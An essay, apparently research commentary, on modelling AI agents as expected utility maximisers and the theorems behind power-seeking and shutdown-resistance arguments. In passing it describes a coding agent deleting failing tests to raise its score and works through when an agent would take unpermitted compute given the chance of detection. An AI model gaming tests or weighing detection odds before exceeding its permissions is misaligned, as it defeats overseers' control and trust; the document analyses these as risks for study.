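# Modelling AI agents as utility maximisers: the theorems this makes available and the risk arguments built on them

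## What it means to describe an agent by a utility function

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Economists have long modelled consumers and investors this way, and many theorists of AI risk use the same model for advanced AI systems. One reason is that much of the existing mathematics of optimisation applies once a goal is written as a function to be maximised. Theorists have used that mathematics to argue that an AI system will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, that optimising hard for a slightly wrong measure can do harm, that power is useful for most goals, and that a maximiser may have reason to stop people from switching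 it off.

Each of those arguments combines utility maximisation with other assumptions about the agent and its situation. To separate the two, we need to know what describing an agent by a utility function involves on its own.

### The parts of the model

Outcomes are the ways things could turn out. The agent's beliefs are probabilities: how likely each outcome is, supposing the agent takes a given action. The feasible set is everything the agent is able to bring about, given its resources and situation, which for a software agent depends on things like its computing power, its budget and its permissions. The utility function gives each outcome its number. Then there is the rule: from the feasible set, choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

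EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who must decide whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the probability of rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
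| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Both actions are lotteries, the field's term for probability distributions over outcomes. Leaving the umbrella is a lottery with a 60% chance of "wet" and a 40% chance of "dry and free", so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is a lottery with one possible outcome, which has utility 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

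If the utilities change to 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, the three outcomes keep their ranking. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The choice changes because "encumbered" was halfway between the worst and best outcomes in the first version and is now only a third of the way up, while leaving the umbrella still gives a 40% chance of the best outcome. Choices under uncertainty therefore depend on the spacing between outcomes as well as their ranking.

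A utility function need not represent pleasure, money or self-interest. If a person would rather give a sum to charity than spend it on dinners, their utility function assigns the donation a higher value. The model also separates what an agent wants from what it can do. More money or better tools enlarge the agent's feasible set without changing its utility function.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

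The standard way to find how far apart an agent's utilities are is to look at its attitude to gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If you like a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

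This procedure assumes that you value gambles by their expected utility in the first place. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern removed that assumption in the 1940s. They started from preferences alone and asked which preferences one can represent as expected utility maximisation. Their answer was four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
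- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it also likes "B with probability *p*, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C and *p* are.

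The theorem is that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof follows the holiday example and builds the utilities from the agent's preferences. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. By continuity, every other outcome is as good to the agent as some gamble between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how much the agent likes the lottery. After all the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the overall chance of the best one equals the original lottery's expected utility. An agent that satisfies the axioms prefers a higher chance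 of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices. The theorem fixes utilities only up to this choice of scale and zero point, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. So an outcome has no absolute utility, and comparing one agent's 10 with another agent's 10 is meaningless without some further assumption.

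People have disputed each of the axioms. Completeness is doubtful when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory. If "prefers" just means "would choose", completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to do something. It's a substantive claim only if preferences are judgements that underlie choices. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it had at the start and less money. Continuity implies that you would accept some tiny risk of death for \$10. Many people who deny this would still cross a road to pick up a \$10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

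Independence is the axiom that people break most famously. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices, which one can set up with a hundred tickets. In the first you can have \$2,400 for certain, or a draw in which 33 tickets pay \$2,500, 66 pay \$2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, you choose between a draw in which 34 tickets pay \$2,400 and a draw in which 33 tickets pay \$2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain \$2,400 in the first choice and the shot at \$2,500 in the second. The first of these preferences requires

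0.34 × U(\$2,400) > 0.33 × U(\$2,500) + 0.01 × U(\$0),

and the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. No utility function over sums of money can deliver both, so the theorem does rule something out. It does so, though, only while the outcomes are plain sums of money. If "nothing, after I turned down a certain \$2,400" counts as an outcome of its own, the contradiction disappears.

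Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that each lottery comes with known probabilities, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to estimate the chance of bad weather herself. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a stronger theorem in 1954, in which preferences that satisfy his axioms determine the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. His theorem requires the agent to have preferences over a much larger set of options, covering every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Some of these are acts no agent could perform, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility's example of an act that produces total bliss for everyone even in the states where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

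### Fitting, predicting and computing

Calling an AI system "an expected utility maximiser" can mean at least three things, and people discussing AI risk often switch between these meanings without saying so.

In the weakest sense, describing a system by a utility function means that its past choices were the best available according to some utility function and some set of beliefs. Any behaviour meets this condition if we describe outcomes in enough detail.

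A stronger meaning is that the system behaves like a maximiser across many situations, so a single utility function, written down in advance, keeps predicting what it does as its options and information change. The theorem's axioms describe this kind of pattern. They cover the agent's preferences between all lotteries, including ones nobody has offered it, so a finite record of past choices can't establish that the axioms hold.

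In the third meaning, the system contains an explicit utility function and computes with it to decide what to do. The theorem doesn't support this claim. A system that looked up the best action for every situation in a huge table would behave exactly like a maximiser without containing a utility function. A program can also contain an explicit utility function but search so badly for good actions that its behaviour doesn't look like maximisation of anything. The post *distinctions when discussing utility functions*, from QURI, a group that wants to encode utility functions in software, distinguishes a "descriptive" utility function, which is someone's best guess at a pattern of preferences or behaviour, from an "operational" one, which is a program that runs. An operational function can be a procedure for estimating utilities when a decision comes up, rather than a finished list of values.

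Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that an agent whose choices fit a probability and a utility function need not *have* them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility lists several others who agree. Suppose an agent's choices fit expected utility with ordinary probabilities. Now square all those probabilities, call the results the agent's "degrees of belief", and replace the decision rule with one that takes the square root of each degree of belief before using it as a weight. Under this new description, the agent's degrees of belief in heads and tails for a fair coin are a quarter each, which breaks the laws of probability, and the agent no longer maximises expected utility relative to its beliefs. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so any reason to prefer one must come from something else.

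Risk arguments depend on which of these meanings is intended. A proposal to make an AI safe by editing its utility function works only if the AI contains one. A prediction about what an AI would do with much more power than it has today is reliable only if the same utility function still describes its behaviour in situations nobody has observed. A description that merely fits past behaviour supports neither. Whether real systems satisfy the axioms, and whether more capable ones will tend to, is a separate and largely empirical question.

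### Continuous, smooth, concave, compact

Most of the mathematics about optimisation requires that a utility function exists and that the function or the feasible set has a convenient shape. Four words for these shapes come up often.

A utility function for money can be drawn as a curve, with money on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis. The function is *continuous* if the curve has no breaks, so a small enough change in money never makes utility jump. It is *smooth* if the curve also has no corners, so that it has a slope everywhere and the slope changes gradually. It is *concave* if the slope never increases from left to right, so each further unit of money adds no more utility than the last.

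A concave utility function represents caution about money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli observed that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Both judgements follow if utility is the square root of wealth, which is a concave function. Someone whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps it and an expected utility of about 71 if he buys the ticket. Someone with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he refuses the ticket and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 if he buys it.

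A set of ordinary quantities, here usually the feasible set, is *compact* if it doesn't extend to infinity and it includes its own edges. "Any amount up to and including \$100" is compact, but "any amount below \$100" isn't, because it leaves out its upper edge. An agent who wants as much money as possible has no best choice from that second set, since for every amount below \$100 there is a slightly larger one that is also below \$100. "Any amount whatever" isn't compact either, because it has no upper limit.

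The continuity axiom concerns probabilities. It requires that for any outcome ranked between a good one and a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as desirable. This doesn't make utility a continuous function of outcomes, because the axiom doesn't define what it means for two outcomes to be close together. According to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare, Herstein and Milnor wrote a 1953 paper to get a version of the theorem without topological assumptions on the lotteries (topology being the mathematics of nearness), and they stated continuity purely in terms of mixing lotteries.

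The axiom restricts the graph very little. Suppose a tenant owes \$1,000 in rent tonight and cares about nothing else. Her utility is 0 for any sum under \$1,000 and 1 for any sum from \$1,000 up. Her expected utility is her probability of making the rent, so her preferences satisfy all four axioms. But the graph of her utility jumps from 0 to 1 at \$1,000 and is flat everywhere else, so it is not continuous, smooth or concave.

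The utility function is guaranteed to be continuous only under a further assumption. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya, 2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for preferences over simple lotteries to have a continuous expected utility function.

One natural-looking way to add continuity, requiring that preferences never jump as one lottery approaches another, rules out any utility function that grows without limit. For example, a lottery with a 1/*n* chance of \$*n* and otherwise nothing gets closer to a certainty of nothing as *n* grows. An agent whose utility equals its dollars values this lottery at 1 for every *n* but values the certainty of nothing at 0, so its preferences jump at the limit.

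The same goes for energy, computing power and any other physical quantity. If an argument about AI needs utility to be smooth or concave in such a quantity, the modeller has to assume that and defend the assumption, because it doesn't follow from the claim that a capable AI would satisfy the axioms.

### A modelling language

For these reasons, it helps to think of the utility framework as a modelling language. It can express many different goals, and it commits its user to very little until they specify particular functions and constraints. Differential equations are similar in that physicists use them to model planets and biologists use them to model rabbit populations, so we learn nothing about either subject just from the fact that someone has written one.

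One commenter on *distinctions when discussing utility functions* worried that a fixed-goal utility maximiser is the most dangerous AI design, since it might keep increasing a number until it had destroyed the universe. QURI replied that a table of how much donors should value a year of life for each kind of animal, or a list of life hacks with an expected value for each, can also meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and hardly anyone finds those frightening. Both had a point, because a utility function can describe any of these. The cases differ in which outcomes the function covers, how strongly something optimises it, and what that optimiser can do.

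An AI coding agent whose utility is the number of software tests that pass might repair the code or delete the failing tests. Which it does depends on whether deletion is in its feasible set, how the count treats a missing test, and whether the utility function includes anything else. Saying that the agent maximises expected utility does not specify any of these. The conclusion of a risk argument in this notation must therefore come from the act of maximising, the shape of the functions, or the particular outcomes and constraints that the modeller chose.

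## Which theorems become available, and what each one needs

Once a modeller has written down a utility function and a feasible set, a good deal of economics and optimisation theory applies to the agent, though the results differ a lot in what they assume. Some hold for anything that reliably picks its best option, even from a list of unrelated plans, and some hold because expected utility is an average. The results familiar from calculus courses mostly need a utility function with a convenient shape, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee.

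### Whether there is a best option

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that if an agent's ranking of all combinations of some physical quantities is complete, transitive and continuous, then some continuous utility function gives higher numbers to better options. The ranking is continuous if, whenever a sequence of options converges to a limit and every option in the sequence is at least as good as B, the limit is also at least as good as B (and likewise for "at most as good").

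Without the no-jumps condition, there may be no utility function of any kind. For example, no utility function can represent an AI system that always prefers less pollution and considers output only to break exact ties. If one could, then at each pollution level it would give one unit of output a higher utility than none, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different pollution levels couldn't overlap, because the system prefers less pollution whatever the output. Each gap would contain a different fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as pollution levels. But pollution levels form a continuous line, which has more points than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

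Debreu's theorem is about ranking outcomes that are certain, and the continuous utility function it provides may not fit preferences over gambles. If the tenant who owes \$1,000 also wanted every extra dollar, the number of dollars would be a continuous utility function for her ranking of sums, but the utilities that fit her attitude to gambles would still jump at \$1,000.

The extreme value theorem guarantees a best option when the utility function is continuous and the set of options is non-empty and compact. Compactness rules out a set like "any amount below \$100", which has no largest amount. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An agent with finitely many options always has a best one, though for real software finding it is the hard part. For example, a language model whose replies have a maximum length has a finite but enormous number of possible replies, so at least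 one is best under any utility function.

### Lagrange multipliers and the price of a resource

Suppose an AI agent has 100 hours of computing time to divide between two projects. If it spends *x* hours on one and *y* on the other, its utility is ln *x* + 3 ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so each further hour on a project adds less utility than the hour before. The agent chooses *x* and *y* to maximise its utility, subject to *x* + *y* = 100.

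At the best division, moving a little time from one project to the other can't gain anything, so the last hour must be worth the same in both places. The slope of ln *x* is 1/*x* and the slope of 3 ln *y* is 3/*y*, so

1/*x* = 3/*y* = λ.

This gives *y* = 3*x*, and since the hours add up to 100, *x* = 25 and *y* = 75. The common value λ is 1/25 = 0.04. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier, and economists call it a shadow price. It is the rate at which the best attainable utility rises as the constraint loosens. If the agent has 101 hours instead of 100, its best attainable utility rises from about 16.171 to about 16.211, an increase of 0.0398. The increase is slightly less than 0.04 because λ falls as the budget grows. At 200 hours, λ is 0.02.

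The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so only the sign of a shadow price and its ratio to the same agent's other shadow prices are meaningful.

The Kuhn–Tucker conditions extend the method to limits that an agent need not use up. Each limit gets its own multiplier, which is never negative and is zero when the limit has slack. Suppose the second project can absorb at most 80 hours. The agent only wanted to give it 75, so raising that cap is worth nothing. If the cap is 60, the agent gives 40 hours to the first project and 60 to the second. An extra hour of total time then goes to the first project and is worth 1/40 = 0.025. Raising the cap by an hour moves an hour from the first project to the second, which is worth 3/60 − 1/40, also 0.025.

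All of this requires smooth functions and constraints that meet a technical condition near the solution, called a constraint qualification. Every best point then satisfies the equations, but other points may satisfy them too. To guarantee that a point satisfying them is best, the usual further assumption is that utility is concave and the feasible set is convex, meaning that any blend of two feasible options is also feasible. If the agent's utility were *x*² + *y*², which is not concave, the slopes would match at 50 hours each, but that division gives the lowest possible utility, 5,000, while putting all 100 hours into either project gives 10,000.

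Modellers sometimes have good reason to assume a particular shape for a utility function. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes work by Jenkins and colleagues on recommender systems, which suggest films or purchases. They gave a deep learning model utility functions that favour blends over extremes, as economists' utility functions usually do, and the model predicted people's choices better. This is evidence about shoppers, so we'd need separate evidence to assume the same shape for an AI system's own goals.

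A positive shadow price gives the shortest derivation of the claim that more resources are useful to an agent. It means that a limit is holding the agent back, so loosening the limit raises the utility the agent can reach. The derivation needs no assumptions about ambition or survival, and it works for almost any goal that uses computing time. A weaker version needs no calculus. An agent with 101 hours can do whatever it could have done with 100 and leave one hour idle, so the extra hour can't make its best option worse. A positive shadow price adds that the agent is strictly better off, but the shadow price isn't always positive. If the agent cares only about finishing a job that takes 20 hours, its shadow price for a 101st hour is zero.

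The figure of 0.04 is the value of an extra hour obtained without risk. Suppose the agent could take one extra hour without permission, but would lose half its budget if caught. Dropping from 100 hours to 50 would reduce its utility by 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, against a possible gain of 0.0398. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 1.4%. Both the penalty and the chance of detection are independent of the shadow price. An argument that goes from "resources are useful" to "the agent will acquire resources" has to supply both. The theorems about power-seeking have the same gap, because a resource can be useful without being worth what the agent would lose or risk to get it.

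### What happens when circumstances change

Suppose the weight on the second project rises from 3 to 3.1. The agent's best attainable utility rises because the 75 hours already on that project count for more and because the agent can shift some time towards it. The envelope theorem is that only the direct effect matters for a small change. Here the direct effect is 0.1 × ln 75 ≈ 0.4317. The full rise, once the agent has switched to the new best division of 24.4 and 75.6 hours, is about 0.4322. Re-dividing the hours adds only about 0.0004 because utility barely changes with small shifts in hours near the best division.

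That explanation relies on the hill being smooth. Textbook versions of the theorem likewise assume that the options form a convex set and that utility is differentiable in the agent's choice. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds without these assumptions, for any set of options, wherever the best attainable value has a slope. The options could be three unrelated computer programs, with nothing "between" them. However, each option's payoff must vary smoothly with the circumstance that is changing. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, gives an easily checked condition, which is that each option's payoff is differentiable in that circumstance and the slopes all stay within some fixed bound.

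An expected utility maximiser with bounded utilities automatically meets that condition when the circumstance is a probability. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it at home is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of rain. Both values are linear in *p*. The walker leaves the umbrella at home when *p* is below 0.5 and takes it when *p* is above 0.5, so the value of her situation falls with slope −10 up to 0.5 and is flat above it. The graph has a corner at 0.5, so it has no slope there. Everywhere else, its slope equals the slope of the value of the action she picks, as the theorem requires.

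An agent can satisfy the envelope formula without being a maximiser, so we can't use the formula to detect one. Sinander considers an agent who picks a number *x* from 0 to 1 and receives *x* times *t*, where *t*, also from 0 to 1, describes the agent's circumstances. The agent should always pick 1, but an agent that always picks 0, the worst choice available, also satisfies the formula exactly.

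Often we only want to know whether a choice will rise or fall when a parameter changes. Calculus can answer this, but *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (Sarver, 2021) lists four requirements: a solution always exists, the objective is twice continuously differentiable, it is strictly concave in the choice, and the best choice is never at the edge of the feasible set. A theorem Donald Topkis proved in 1978 replaces all four with one condition, increasing differences, which means that going from a lower choice to a higher one is worth at least as much when the parameter is high as when it is low. Under this condition, the best choice never falls as the parameter rises, apart from possible switches between tied options.

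Suppose an agent rents a whole number of servers and earns *t* for each task it completes. More servers complete more tasks, so the advantage of renting eight servers over five grows with *t*. Raising *t* therefore never leads the agent to rent fewer servers, whatever the rental prices are. Suppose it rented eight at a low *t* and five at a high *t*. Eight was at least as good as five at the low *t*, so it must be strictly better at the high *t*. Choosing five there contradicts the assumption that the agent maximises.

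Sarver uses a monopolist to show how this reduces the assumptions needed. A calculus proof that the firm produces more when its marginal cost falls may have to assume that the demand curve is concave, which he calls unrealistic. A proof using Topkis's theorem depends only on the cost function, not on the demand curve. It also works when the firm pays a fixed cost as soon as it opens, so that its costs jump.

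When an agent makes several choices at once, they can interfere with each other. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for the set of best choices to rise with the parameters. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, explain its two parts. A higher choice that is worthwhile at a low value of the parameter must still be worthwhile at a high one, and the choices must reinforce each other. Both parts depend only on how the agent ranks its options, not on the spacing of utilities. Amir and Rietzke add that comparing just two regimes, such as a tax and a subsidy, requires a weaker condition. The choices need only reinforce each other in one problem lying between the two, such as having no policy at all. Asking how an AI system would behave when monitored and when unmonitored is a two-regime comparison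 of this sort.

These results don't require smoothness in the choice, but they do assume that the agent's goals satisfy increasing differences. That assumption fails for an agent that has to complete exactly 100 tasks, because it will rent fewer servers when each server gets faster.

### Decisions in sequence

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to break a long plan into single steps. Let V(*s*) be the best expected total payoff an agent can get from situation *s* onwards. Then

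V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*) ],

where *r* is the immediate payoff of action *a*, the sum averages over the situations *s′* that might come next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. The agent doesn't have to compare whole futures. It only has to compare immediate payoffs plus the value of where it would end up.

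Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step where it is, but can spend one step earning nothing to move to a place where it earns 3 per step forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and being in the new place is worth 30, so moving is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and the agent moves. If γ is 0.3, staying is worth about 1.43 and moving about 1.29, so the agent stays. The agent moves only if γ is above 1/3. With the payoffs fixed, the modeller's choice of γ determines what the agent does.

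The equation holds in this form only if payoffs add up over time and the situation's description, *s*, includes everything about the past that still matters. If an agent cares whether it has kept a promise, for example, *s* must include the promise. With bounded payoffs and γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Utility needn't be smooth, but showing that V is differentiable requires further assumptions. *On the Differentiability of the Value Function* (Oyama, 2013) does so by assuming that payoffs are concave and that the best choice stays away from the edge of the feasible set.

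Naudé points out that economists solve problems like managing inventory with the same mathematics that AI researchers use for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. But Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that theorems about power-seeking in the reinforcement learning literature assume agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, which is a fairly specific kind of goal. He works instead with finite decision trees and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. The agent can still reason backward from those outcomes, valuing each branch by the best expected utility it could get after taking it.

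### The geometry of lotteries

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If an outcome has utility 8, each extra percentage point of probability raises its contribution to expected utility by 0.08, whatever the starting probability. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility* notes that maximising expected utility, combined with plausible ethical views, can lead people to focus on unlikely events with very high stakes. This happens because linearity makes a 1% chance of utility 1,000 count as much as a guaranteed utility of 10.

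With three possible outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner makes one outcome certain, and points closer to a corner give its outcome more probability. Lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. If the agent can bring about two lotteries, it can also toss a weighted coin to decide between them, so the feasible set includes every point between the two and is convex. The best feasible lotteries lie on the line with the highest expected utility that still touches the feasible set.

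If a best lottery exists in a feasible set with corners like this, at least one corner is best, so an expected utility maximiser never does strictly better by randomising than it could by picking one of the options it was randomising between. Naudé's method for finding an agent's best lottery, setting the derivative of expected utility to zero, works for dividing hours between projects with logarithmic payoffs. It doesn't work for probabilities in general, because expected utility is linear in them, and a sloping straight line is highest at one end, where its slope isn't zero.

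The value of a situation is then the maximum of a linear function over a convex set. Tarsney's model represents each situation by its set of attainable lotteries and values it at the highest expected utility in the set. A firm's maximum profit has the same mathematical form, with prices in place of utilities and quantities in place of probabilities. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, maximum profit is a convex function of prices, doubles if every price doubles, and has slopes equal to the quantities the firm chooses. The same properties hold for a situation's value as a function of utilities, so if an outcome's utility rises slightly, the situation's value rises by that amount times the probability with which the agent was going to bring the outcome about.

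Convexity also allows separating-hyperplane arguments, which rely on the theorem that two convex sets with no points in common can be separated by a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). Suppose plan A has utility 10 if one candidate wins an election and 0 if the other does, plan B has the reverse, and plan C has 4 either way. Plan C is never best, whatever the agent's probabilities, because either A or B always has an expected utility of at least 5. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected utility of 5 whoever wins, so it always beats C. More generally, with finitely many plans and states, every plan is either best under some assignment of probabilities or worse than some mixture in every state. Theorists use results of this kind to get from "nothing beats this choice in every case" to "the agent acts as if it had these probabilities or weights", a step that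 several coherence arguments need.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good used the linearity to prove that free information never lowers expected utility. In the umbrella example with a 0.6 chance of rain, the walker's best option is worth 5. Suppose she also gets a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. It predicts rain with probability 0.56, in which case she takes the umbrella and gets 5. If it predicts dry weather, which has probability 0.44, the chance of rain falls to about 27%, so she leaves the umbrella at home, which is worth about 7.27. Her expected utility is then 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 6. A perfect forecast would raise it to 7, and one no better than chance would leave it at 5.

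An expected-utility maximiser deciding whether to take an umbrella can't do worse on average by seeing a forecast first, because she could always ignore it. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the value of always taking the umbrella, averaged over the possible forecasts, equals its value with no forecast. The theorem also assumes that the agent updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, that she will choose the best option afterwards, and that looking at the forecast changes nothing else. That last condition often fails when other people are involved, for instance if an insurer raises your premium on learning that you took a genetic test. The off-switch game, in which an AI system can leave a decision to a human who knows more, uses the same inequality.

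### Sorting the theorems

The table groups the results by what does most of the work in each.

| Result | What does the work | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A larger feasible set never lowers the best attainable utility | maximisation alone | nothing |
| Monotone comparative statics | maximisation alone | choices that become more worthwhile as the parameter rises |
| Envelope theorem for arbitrary options | maximisation alone | payoffs that vary smoothly with the circumstance |
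| Bellman's equation under uncertainty | linearity in probabilities | payoffs that add up over time; a full description of the situation |
| A corner lottery is best; separating hyperplanes | linearity in probabilities | a convex feasible set with corners; for the separation results, the ability to randomise |
| Good's theorem | linearity in probabilities | Bayesian updating; information with no cost or side effects |
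| Debreu's theorem; extreme value theorem | continuity added by the modeller | a complete, transitive ranking for Debreu's; a compact feasible set for the extreme value theorem |
| Lagrange and Kuhn–Tucker conditions | smoothness added by the modeller | well-behaved constraints; concavity to ensure that a solution is best |
| A differentiable value function in Bellman's equation | concavity added by the modeller | a best choice away from the edge |

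The table contains two versions of the claim that resources are useful. The first, that more resources can't hurt, is in the top row and applies to nearly any competent agent, whatever its goals. The second, that one more hour is worth 0.04, depends on the Lagrange row, so anyone estimating how much an AI system would give up for an extra hour has to defend the assumption of logarithmic utility.

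### Doing without independence or completeness

The economist Mark Machina showed in 1982 that much of the standard analysis of risk still holds without the independence axiom. For an expected utility maximiser, making an outcome more likely raises the value of a lottery at a rate equal to that outcome's utility, and this rate is the same for every lottery. Machina assumed only that the agent's valuation of lotteries is smooth, and let the rates differ between lotteries. Close to any lottery, the agent then behaves approximately like an expected utility maximiser, with what Machina called a local utility function. If all the local utility functions are increasing, the agent likes every shift of probability towards better outcomes. If they are all concave, it dislikes risk in large gambles as well as small ones. Such an agent can make both of the choices that Allais described.

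Much of the calculus of risk therefore depends on smoothness and doesn't need independence. Machina's agents do lose the linear geometry. He later gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Expected utility doesn't allow a lottery on the line between two certainties to be preferred to both. Her preference also creates a problem for Bellman's equation, because once the coin has landed she must choose between the children again, and she seems to have the same reason as before to toss it. Machina's answer was that she should take the earlier toss into account by including it in the description of her situation. Good's theorem can fail as well. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that agents who violate independence will in some situations turn down free information.

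In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom, so for some pairs of lotteries his agents neither prefer one nor judge the two equally good. He proved that, with suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever the agent has a preference. But the function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't, so a higher expected utility doesn't always mean that the agent prefers that lottery. Many functions meet Aumann's condition, and they rank those pairs differently, so no single one can be called the agent's utility function.

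Without completeness, we may be unable to predict what an agent will do with its resources, but more resources can still be useful to it. Suppose an agent divides 100 hours between two projects, giving *x* hours to one and *y* to the other, and prefers one division to another only if ln *x* + 3 ln *y* and 3 ln *x* + ln *y* both rank it higher. It has no preference between 25/75 and 75/25, so we can't predict which it will choose. Yet it prefers having 101 hours, since it could then improve on either division according to both functions. The shadow price of an hour is 0.04 under both. Whether others can exploit such an agent is a separate dispute.

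### Why the model has stayed in use

Given these alternatives, it isn't obvious why so much writing on AI risk starts from expected utility. Tarsney, who uses it himself, calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". He also doubts the common argument that agents who don't maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, so optimisation would weed them out. He uses it because it's the standard account of instrumental rationality in the field and leaves the content of the agent's goals open.

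Other defenders like the model's generality, because it describes a person and a search program in the same notation, so we can compare them and apply the same theorems to both. They add that nobody has an equally good formalism for goal-directed systems that fall short of maximising. Aumann's theory assumes less, but it doesn't provide the single utility function that most of the arguments use. I think these are reasons of convenience, which explain why theorists use the model but don't give us grounds to expect that AI systems will fit it.

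One defence of modelling AI agents as utility maximisers concerns self-modification. An agent that can rewrite its own code, and whose preferences conflict or shift over time, may have reason to change itself. A maximiser judges any change to its utility function by its current one, so it will usually have no reason to make the change. Defenders claim only that they know of no design that is less obviously unstable. They also argue that a fixed utility function makes the alignment problem simpler, so if we can't align an agent that has one, a messier agent will probably be no easier to align.

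Critics have used the same consideration against the model. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for \$100. On heads it gives you \$10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you \$100, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth \$4,950 on average, so an agent that could rewrite itself then would make itself pay. After seeing tails, it would still give weight to an outcome it knows didn't happen. The usual argument for independence depends on agents disregarding the branches that didn't happen. If stable agents don't disregard them, that argument no longer supports independence, and stability is no longer a reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility.

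One reply is that such an agent still maximises expected utility over whole policies chosen in advance. It may, but critics argue that nothing now forces it to, since it chooses a policy once, using a fixed set of beliefs, and could rank policies by a rule that violates independence.

Other critics think the case for worrying about AI does not depend on modelling it as a utility maximiser. People seek power without having a fixed ranking of all outcomes, and an AI system could too if it pursued goals competently, or if training and competition favoured systems that gain influence. These critics think that arguing about ideal maximisers distracts from more likely dangers, and that people who reject the model may wrongly dismiss the dangers too.

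Naudé argues, more reassuringly, that expected utility theory suits only "small worlds", meaning narrow and simple settings, and that worries about alignment may be somewhat less urgent there. That follows only for systems that stay in such settings. In open-ended settings, the theory's poor fit makes an AI agent harder to predict but doesn't limit what the agent can do.

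## Why the model predicts nothing until the utility function is restricted

If outcomes include everything an agent does, any behaviour maximises some utility function. There is a simple recipe for writing down such a function, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it to criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that we should expect highly optimised agents to look coherent to us.

### Shah's construction

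If an outcome is a complete history of the world, including every action the agent takes, we can assign utility 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to every other. At each step, any other action would make that history impossible, so no alternative has a higher expected utility. This holds even if chance affects what happens next, and it also holds for a rock if we count lying still as an action.

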